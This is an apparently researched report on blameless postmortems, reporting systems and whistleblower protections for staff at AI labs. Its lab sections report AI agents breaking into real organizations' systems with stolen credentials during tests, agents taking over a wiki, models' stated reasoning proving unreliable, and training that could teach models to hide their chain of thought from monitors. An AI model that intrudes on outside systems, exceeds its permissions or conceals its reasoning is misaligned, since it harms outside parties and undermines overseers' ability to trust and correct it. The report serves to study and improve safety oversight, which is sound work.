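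OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also stated publicly that the testers had noticed something important, which gave other staff a reason to report a suspicion they can't yet prove. But the published review lists no owners or deadlines for the promised changes. It also doesn't discuss whether the launch schedule affected the decision, which a tester would most want to know before raising a doubt next time.

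### Faults that never set off an alarm

Google's triggers suit a service that stops working. Models more often get slightly worse, or develop a behavioral flaw, while continuing to answer. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving poor answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's review, which found three overlapping faults. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the fault's worst hour. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the models' output. The third, a hidden bug in a compiler, which translates code for the hardware, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

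An engineer at OpenAI publicly praised Anthropic's staff for the investigation and the write-up. Mike Hearn, a software developer, criticized the apparent lack of automated tests for small pieces of the code, and objected that Anthropic's main remedy was to rely more on evaluations of the models. Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' complaints.

In spring 2026, users again noticed a problem before Anthropic could confirm it, when its programming tool, Claude Code, seemed to get worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three separate changes. One introduced a bug that made the model keep forgetting its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product, partly because an experiment running only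 inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Even employees who feel safe reporting problems can't report a fault that doesn't appear in the version they use. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the seven-week wait for an explanation and argues that users needed information while the problem continued. A thorough postmortem can't meet that need, so a lab should also promptly tell people, including any employee who reported the fault, that it is investigating.

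*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's most useful review of a fault that developed slowly. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed this asked colleagues to include the two words in a check for odd verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after another increase. It had been training an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favor such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. When OpenAI found the cause, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training.

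Goblins are harmless, but a model could pick up a habit of deceiving people in the same way. No measurement had flagged the goblin habit, and the first check included it only because an employee asked. A lab can make a staff member's request enough to start a small review of an odd pattern, even before anyone has shown that the pattern matters.

### Repairs that nobody finishes

Engineers often complain that teams write a postmortem, agree on actions and then return to their real work. Google's second chapter warns against rewarding people for writing postmortems but not for completing the actions. Twice a year, Google holds "FixIt" weeks with small prizes for the engineers who complete the most actions, though this favors easy ones.

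A training error at Anthropic suggests that when a developer fixes a mistake too narrowly, a similar one can follow. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehavior. If the training process also grades this reasoning, the model may learn to hide anything that would lower its score. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to grading in about 8% of training episodes. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller amount in an earlier model, and Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that Anthropic should have changed its whole process once it noticed that error. Redwood guesses that a couple of person-weeks of work would have been enough, and suspects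 that many teams could make the mistake while nobody was responsible for preventing it, though it calls this speculation.

In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks a model practices on) for about a month and overhauled the system. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even afterwards, flawed environments sometimes stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

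OpenAI made a similar grading mistake and discovered it by building a tool that searched past training runs for it. Before publishing its account, the company showed a draft to Redwood Research, which could not assess some key claims because the draft left out crucial information. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. An outside reader can improve a postmortem in this way because colleagues who know the background may not notice what is missing.

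### A first explanation can be wrong

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real organizations' systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week after the search began. The main cause was a misunderstanding with an outside partner, which left internet access open in a test that was supposed to have none. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible.

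Anthropic later corrected this account. Its search had missed some runs, including one with a fourth incident, from January. It had also called the incidents mainly an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning included statements that they were in a simulation. Researchers reran the models with altered evidence and concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs.

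A blameless review relies on candid accounts from the people involved. When a model took part, reviewers have to test its account by experiment, because a promise not to punish it gives them no reason to trust what it says. The correction is also a good reason to treat a fast postmortem as a first version and set a date to reopen it. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation and will allow employees to share confidential information with it. Employees may tell METR details they would not put in a document their managers will read.

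### Unspoken blame and the people who set the deadline

Colleagues can still know who did what when a postmortem leaves out names, and a manager who is polite in the meeting can still hold the incident against someone when deciding bonuses. Google's second chapter gives an invented example of a vice president who says that "someone must have known beforehand this was a bad idea". It suggests that an engineer steer the conversation back by asking whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. This is a sensible reply, but it requires someone to correct a senior executive in front of others, which is one of the things employees are most reluctant to do. It would be safer to give that job to the person running the meeting and to bar managers from using a postmortem as evidence against anyone in a performance review.

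Blameless postmortems can also protect people in power. Google writes its postmortems on the assumption that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is fair to Phil, who misread a number, but too generous to a manager who knew about a risk and accepted it to meet a deadline. If reviewers blame "the process", the manager may be free to do it again.

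Reviewers using Allspaw's method can ask why the manager's decision made sense at the time, just as they would for an engineer's, including what the manager knew and who wanted the launch by Thursday. They can then change who has the power to make that decision. A separate panel can deal with any signs of recklessness or concealment under the lab's just culture rules. The two processes should stay separate because people will not speak freely in a meeting that may turn into a disciplinary hearing.

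### A postmortem for the faulty test

Suppose an overnight update removed one of the model's tools, and the department head had told the team to skip the log check. The engineer reports the fault two days before the launch. The lab's postmortem might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The network break-in test gave too low a score because a tool failed to load in 30 of 90 attempts. |
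| Impact | The launch committee accepted a success rate of 20% (18 of 90). Had the model succeeded in all 30 faulty attempts, the rate would have been 53%, above the 40% threshold for extra safeguards. A rerun gave 32% (29 of 90). The launch moved from Thursday to the following Monday. |
| Timeline | Thursday night: a shared software update removes the tool. Friday to Sunday: the test runs. Monday: the department head asks for the score without a log check, and the committee accepts it. Tuesday: an engineer reads the logs and reports the fault, and the committee orders a rerun. Friday: the rerun ends. |
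| Contributing causes | The scoring program counted a missing tool as a failure by the model. Updates could change a test's software without its owner knowing. The schedule left no time for the log check, which takes half a day. The department head thought the risk was small because the last six checks had found nothing. |
| Luck | The engineer was reading these logs for another reason. No alarm would have revealed the fault before the launch. |

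| Action | Owner | Due | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the score if a tool fails to load | Evaluation tools lead | One week | A trial run without the tool produces no score |
| Block software updates while a test is running | Infrastructure lead | Two weeks | A trial update during a test fails |
| Check other tests that used the updated software | Head of testing | Three days | The committee has a list of affected tests and corrected scores |
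| Require a log check by another department, and leave time for a rerun | Launch committee chair | Before the next launch | The committee's form rejects a score without a checker's name |

The rerun did not change the decision, but the engineer deserves the same credit as if the score had crossed the threshold. The document identifies the department head by role because his instruction contributed to the problem. It gives his reason without calling him careless, and the last action it lists removes his power to skip the check. If the reviewers learned that he had known about the missing tool, they would refer that to the separate panel.

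If the engineer had written the faulty set-up file herself, the reviewers would need to ask her why she thought it was complete. She might have copied a template that used to load the tool automatically, and then every team that used the template would have the same fault. The file's history would show that she made the mistake, but probably not where she copied the file from.

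## Do immunity and anonymity bring out more reports?

A blameless postmortem protects people once their colleagues know that something went wrong, but someone still deciding whether to mention a problem needs protection earlier. Immunity spares people the penalty for a mistake if they report it. Anonymity means nobody knows who made the report. Confidentiality is weaker because the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from everyone else.

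### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) notes that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the airline also told the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

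The FAA opened its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive them. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and it recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it asked NASA, which has no such powers, to run a new program at the FAA's expense. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month at first.

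The rise from zero to 400 reports a month is good evidence that it matters who receives them. But a senior FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so NASA's involvement may not explain the whole increase.

### How the immunity works

Pilots who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) put their name and address on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. An analyst can phone the pilot if something is unclear. NASA then returns the strip as proof that the pilot reported, removes everything else that could identify the pilot, and destroys the original report. Wood (2012), in *ASRS marks 1 million reports*, reports the program director's statement that NASA had never violated a reporter's confidentiality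 in 36 years and a million reports.

The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

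NASA (2017) adds that air traffic controllers come under a separate program.

These conditions resemble the discount for confessing in the economic model of self-reporting, and the deadline rewards people for coming forward early. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but they can't count on the waiver twice in five years because the FAA can still record a violation. The rule about accidents means the protection mainly covers near misses.

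### Has it made flying safer?

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. The annual number fell from about 108,000 in 2019 to 66,000 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the number of reports depends on the amount of flying as well as on people's candor. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

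NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. It sends alerts to organizations that can act, and it issued 36 that February. Some alerts lead to visible repairs. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA also says its reports contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks at critical stages of a flight.

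Any claim that these changes prevented crashes is an inference, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976, and nobody kept part of the country out of the system for comparison. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them and NASA, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, does not verify them.

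### Hiding one answer among many

Pilots have to trust NASA to keep their names secret. Another method adds deliberate errors to the records, which gives people some protection even if the records leak. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested it in phone interviews with workers at two plants of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked each worker whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

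For some of the workers, chosen at random, the survey software recorded every "yes" correctly but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this before asking the questions. If the records leaked, a supervisor who saw a "yes" beside somebody's name couldn't tell whether that person had complained or the software had changed the answer.

Suppose a lab uses this method to ask 100 researchers whether a manager has told them to skip a safety check this year. Ten say yes and 90 say no. The software changes 18 of the 90, so it records 28 yeses. Only about a third of the people on that list said yes. But the lab knows what fraction of "no" answers the software changes, f, so it can work back to the true total:

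share who said yes = (recorded share − f) / (1 − f) = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10.

If the software decides separately for each "no", it won't change exactly 18 every time, and this typically shifts the estimate up or down by about 5 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by choosing in advance two of every ten records to record as "yes" whatever the worker said. In the example, fixing the total at 20 in 100 reduces the typical error to about 1.5 points.

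An older version of this method, from 1965, has people roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Frightened people often ignore the die and say no. That removes the protection for everyone else and prevents researchers from calculating the true total. Letting the software change the answers avoids this problem, but workers must trust that it does what the interviewer says.

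The results cover 2,143 workers.

| Behavior by the supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The researchers also tried having interviewers chat with workers first to build trust, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, but neither had a clear effect.

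Confusion doesn't seem to explain the increases. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one of two questions about it wrong, but when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points remained. The explanation also included a general assurance that it was safe to report. If that had made workers more candid, they should also have been more candid when interviewers later asked everyone directly about requests for leave, but they weren't. Boudreau and colleagues still don't consider the matter settled.

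They also assume that nobody made a false accusation. That is plausible here because managers saw only totals, so a lie could not get a particular supervisor fired. It would be less plausible if the answers affected promotions.

The survey also showed that victims were often the only one on their team. In teams where at least one worker reported threats, the chance that a second had done so was 17%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%. An employer that waits for a second complaint before acting would miss most cases. An AI developer that does the same would miss a faulty safety test that only one engineer has examined.

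A lab could use this method to learn how often managers skip checks, but not to find a particular fault. In the example, it would learn that about ten researchers had been told to skip a check, but it wouldn't know which check to repeat.

### Do companies with busy hotlines have fewer lawsuits?

Many companies have a hotline, a telephone number or website where staff can report misconduct with or without giving a name. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from more than 900 listed companies. The records came from NAVEX, a hotline provider, and the researchers had no names and could not read the reports. Welch's *Value of Compliance Data* (2021) puts the collection at nearly 2 million reports from 2004 to 2017. Stubben and Welch summarized an early version of their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog,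 2018).

Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their hotlines more had less legal trouble afterwards. Compared with an average company, one whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, roughly in the top sixth, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

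If companies received many reports mainly because they had many problems, they should also have had more lawsuits. They had fewer, and Stubben and Welch suggest this is because reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

But the companies with busy hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable, and among larger companies they had stronger corporate governance. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports don't prevent any. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something like an experiment in which randomly chosen companies promoted their hotlines and others did not. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* points out that such evidence is rare because these systems are hard to study in real companies.

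This finding, like the hospital studies, is a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news. It gives less support to anonymity in particular, because the researchers counted both named and anonymous reports.

### Someone to talk to

Hospitals and other healthcare organizations in England have staff called Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom any worker can approach in confidence. The scheme came from a 2015 review by the lawyer Sir Robert Francis. Guardians make sure that someone responds, that the worker hears the outcome, and that managers learn what stops people from speaking up. They don't usually investigate problems themselves. There are more than 1,500 guardians, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

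Workers brought 37,770 cases to guardians in the year to March 2026, up from 7,087 in 2017/18, according to the National Guardian's Office (*Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*, 2026). Only 12.4% of the latest cases were anonymous. People who want anonymity may prefer other routes, but tens of thousands of workers were evidently willing to give their names to someone outside their chain of command.

In 1,104 cases (2.9%, down from 5.1% in 2017/18), guardians recorded signs that a worker had suffered for speaking up. This probably understates the problem. A worker may not know why she missed a promotion, and the guardian may never hear about it if it happens after her case has closed.

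Among the 10,387 workers who gave feedback, 75.9% said they would speak up again, compared with 85.3% in 2019/20. Few of the rest said no, but the share who didn't know had more than doubled, to 14.3%. One possible reason is that workers doubt that speaking up will change anything, since a guardian can make it safer to speak but can't make a hospital fix the problem. In the 2025 survey of National Health Service (NHS) staff, 61.5% felt safe raising any concern, but only 47.6% believed their organization would act on it.

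Patient safety or quality featured in 17.5% of cases, while about 41% involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior and a similar share involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. A case can fall into more than one category. A lab that appointed a guardian might also hear more about difficult managers than about faulty tests. That could still help, because an engineer who fears her manager is unlikely to report shortcuts he takes.

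The national office that supported guardians closed on June 30, 2026, after a government-commissioned review recommended moving its work elsewhere. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains that NHS England now collects the national figures and advises guardians, while employers are responsible for choosing guardians and making sure they are trained. The office's independent reviews of how organizations treat people who speak up have ended. Some people who responded to the plans worried that guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from NHS England because it is also a regulator, the same objection pilots had to the FAA.

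### What anonymity costs

Investigators can question a named reporter, but they may be unable to get more information from an anonymous one. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators at least partly confirmed 34% of the anonymous reports they could assess, compared with 50% of the named ones.

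Anonymous reporters also tend to report different things, so that gap doesn't mean they lie more. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of all reports on that subject. For rudeness and similar behavior at work, 43% of reports were anonymous and investigators confirmed 48% of the total. Still, false and trivial reports are harder to filter out when nobody knows who sent them, because the investigator can't consider whether the person had access to the test or ask for a log entry that would quickly settle the matter.

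A small team can also often guess who wrote an anonymous report. Suppose the engineer with the faulty test writes that a tool failed to load in a third of attempts. Only someone who had opened the logs could know that, and the system may record who opened them. If she leaves out the details to protect herself, whoever receives the report may not be able to find the fault.

A lab can't promote, pay or even thank someone it can't identify. But it could give each anonymous reporter a receipt, like the pilots' strip, so she could claim credit later if she decided it was safe.

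Two-way messaging can help investigators follow up with anonymous reporters. The reporter typically gets a case number and a password, which she can use to log in later and answer the investigator's questions. The investigator can also tell her what came of her report, which makes reporting seem less futile. But this only works if she logs back in. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, reporters returned at least once for 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%.

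Messaging can also be slow. The median case in 2025 took 28 days to close, and the engineer has two days before the launch. NASA's analysts avoid this problem because they know who sent the report and can phone that person before removing the name.

### Protecting someone in a team of ten

In a team of ten researchers who all know who ran a given test, anonymity does little to protect someone who reports a fault in it. The lab needs protections that still work when everyone has guessed who made the report.

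The most useful protection is immunity for honest mistakes. A lab could adapt the FAA's conditions by waiving penalties for anyone who reports an unintended fault within, say, two working days of noticing it. It should drop the FAA's five-year limit, which would give researchers a reason to hide a second mistake. The waiver should also cover a colleague who made the mistake and cooperates, even if somebody else reports it first. Otherwise an engineer could protect herself only by exposing someone she works with every day to punishment, and the Afghan experiment on reporting absent colleagues suggests that many people would rather stay quiet.

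The team also needs a named person outside the department who can receive reports in confidence. Like NASA, this person should have no say in anyone's discipline or pay. Unlike NASA or a hospital guardian, they should be able to take a fault straight to the launch committee and get an answer the same day. If the department head caused the fault, they will probably guess which engineer reported it, so somebody else should write that engineer's next performance review.

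The altered-answer survey doesn't suit a team this small. If the software gives each "no" an independent one-in-five chance of becoming a "yes", a team in which nobody complained will still show three or more yeses about a third of the time. If the software sets exactly two records to "yes", a third "yes" proves that somebody complained. A lab should therefore combine the answers from many teams and never publish results for a single team.

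The same idea works better for a small team when the lab applies it to reruns. Suppose a lab runs 100 safety tests a quarter and repeats five of them because of reports. If it also repeats 19 of the other 95 at random, only about one in five reruns follows a report, and the team can't tell which. The random reruns would use computing time, but they would also find some unnoticed faults. They would hide a reporter's identity less well two days before a launch, when colleagues may remember who was reading the logs.

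An anonymous channel is still worth having, and California law requires the largest AI developers to provide one. It suits engineers who trust nobody inside the company with their names, and it works for concerns that dozens of people could have raised. If only two or three people could have seen a fault, colleagues may guess who reported it. The lab should tell staff this plainly, so that nobody relies on secrecy it can't provide.

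## What do frontier labs offer staff who report, and what has happened to those who did?

An AI developer's reporting policy sets out whom staff may tell about a safety problem, how soon they should get an answer and what protection they have. OpenAI (2026) published a revised version of its Raising Concerns Policy on January 12. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company, and it divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns.

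### OpenAI's two procedures

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, for example through fraud, harassment, mishandling restricted data or intentionally violating OpenAI's rules on AI safety. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its testing or launch processes and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities.

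A faulty safety test is therefore a safety concern. A department head who told the team to skip the log check may have committed misconduct, but only if a written rule required the check. If the team checked the logs only out of habit, the engineer's report would probably count as a safety concern too.

OpenAI promises more to people who report misconduct than to people who raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of misconduct, including retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask whether anyone has punished them. For safety concerns, the compliance team consults experts and tells the reporter when the review is over. The policy sets no deadlines for this process, so an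 engineer who raises a concern two days before a launch can't tell from it whether she will get an answer in time.

OpenAI also says that its review of a safety concern is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. Such a review would help the engineer with the faulty test, because the launch committee didn't know that a tool had failed to load. It would have been less useful to the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning, so a reviewer could conclude that the process had worked even though the decision was bad.

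OpenAI employees can take a safety concern to the compliance team at any time, although the company prefers them to start with ordinary discussion. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance staff can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the line, and OpenAI says it can't see data that would identify the reporter. The compliance team decides whether to pass a serious concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the policy gives the reporter no way to appeal that decision.

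OpenAI's definition of retaliation is broad enough to include isolating someone or singling them out for negative treatment, as well as dismissing or demoting them. It therefore accounts for the slow damage that, according to Milliken and colleagues, can follow once people label a colleague a troublemaker. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who resents a report could give the engineer who made it a poor review and call it honest feedback, and the engineer would have to show that the report was the real reason.

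In one passage of its policy, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a proper debate. If they did, OpenAI advises, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A company can't reopen every decision that somebody dislikes. But an employee who already half believes she shouldn't challenge her boss without solid proof may take the advice as a reason to stay quiet, even though OpenAI asks people elsewhere in the policy to raise concerns early.

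Staff may also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The policy doesn't give them the same freedom to contact journalists or outside safety groups, except where European law does. It lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

### What the other labs disclose

Anthropic has a reporting process for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests and safeguards more capable models. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. That officer helps make the decisions that staff might complain about, so the policy also required a way to take complaints about the officer to board members. Anthropic has since rewritten the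 policy.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Anthropic: breaches of its scaling policy (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Risk of harm from models or products | Failure to follow the scaling policy |
| Channels | Manager, HR, legal, security or compliance staff, Integrity Line | Normal discussion, compliance staff, Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer |
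| Who examines it | An investigation team | Compliance staff with subject experts | The company, which promised to track and investigate every report |
| Route to the board | Possible notice to the Audit Committee | Possible escalation to the Safety and Security Committee | Regular updates from the officer; complaints about the officer go to board members |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
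| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Published outcomes | None promised | None promised | None promised for individual reports |

Anthropic's process is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers breaches of the company's rules, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any of them. But if the scaling policy requires a sound test, the engineer only has to show that the test was broken, not that the model is dangerous.

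Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024, OpenAI gave up the exit agreements that restricted its former employees.

Neither company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the scaling policy and admitted several lapses. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it might have been able to get slightly better performance from its models in some tests. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. These admissions came from a company review, so they don't show what happens when an individual employee objects.

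Google DeepMind's staff are covered by its parent company's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline. Meta has a similar code and hotline. Staff can report a faulty test through these channels, but companies designed them mainly for matters such as bribery, harassment and conflicts of interest, so the person who answers may not know what a dangerous-capability test is.

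xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, devoted a single sentence of its August 2025 risk framework to the subject. The sentence stated that employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A test that wrongly makes a model look safe is rarely an imminent threat, and the sentence did not explain whom to tell inside the company.

### Grades for policies

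The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, including on their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 it found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and noted that the company did so only after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. In the December 2025 edition, the institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta lower grades.

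Those overall grades cover much more than reporting, including each company's risk assessments and current harms. They also predate OpenAI's revised policy and the disputes of 2026. Outside graders mostly have to rely on documents and the answers companies choose to give. Readers can't infer from a grade what share of a lab's safety problems its staff report, just as they couldn't have learned from a hospital's policy that its staff reported one in seven cases of harm.

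Publishing a whistleblowing policy is still useful because employees can compare the company's conduct with its promises, and a lawyer can point out a gap in the policy before it leaves someone unprotected.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI company staff. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish "covered employees" for certain disclosures, or make rules that prevent those disclosures. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but a product engineer who notices a safety fault may not. California's older whistleblower law still protects any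 employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

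The engineer would struggle to show a catastrophic risk. She knows that a tool failed to load, but until someone reruns the test, she doesn't know how capable the model is or how many people it could hurt. She might do better by arguing that the company broke SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promises a sound test before launch and the company knowingly relies on a broken one, she may have reasonable cause to report a violation even if she can't show a catastrophic risk.

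Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Staff often stay silent because they believe nobody will answer or suspect that a manager will bury the report. These rules address both concerns, but monthly and quarterly deadlines don't help much when a launch is days away.

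An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway, for legitimate reasons. This makes it harder for the company to disguise a punishment as performance management. But she still has to bring a case, possibly while unemployed and without her unvested equity, and the court may take years to decide it.

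The European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If someone suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

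Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public. According to OpenAI's policy, its European staff may be protected if they reported a problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if they expect that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. However, the report must concern a breach of EU law. The protection also mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most staff at the American labs do not.

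The main proposal for a US federal law is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, later go to court, and recover double back pay. An employment contract could not take these rights away. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

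Staff at listed companies, which now include Anthropic, have some federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer could rely on it if she reasonably believed that her employer was deceiving investors about a safety test. This protects her only indirectly if her real worry is that the model could hurt people.

### Outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in

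The strongest recent test of these arrangements followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke in with stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman.

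OpenAI then gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research six days to examine internal records of the incident. In its report, published in late August, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The researchers called the investigation "brief", and Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics faulted OpenAI for allowing so little time and access.

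Other problems also reached the public through outsiders. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that during its tests, agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers found it. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organizations to misaligned activity by its agents, and it conceded that it needed clearer disclosure standards.

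It isn't known whether employees had pressed for earlier disclosure. The two employees' warnings to executives about monitoring became public only because The New York Times saw their messages. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered Representative Greg Casar's questions on August 31, according to a later letter summarized in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Congress can therefore ask a company about its safety record without learning that staff had warned executives.

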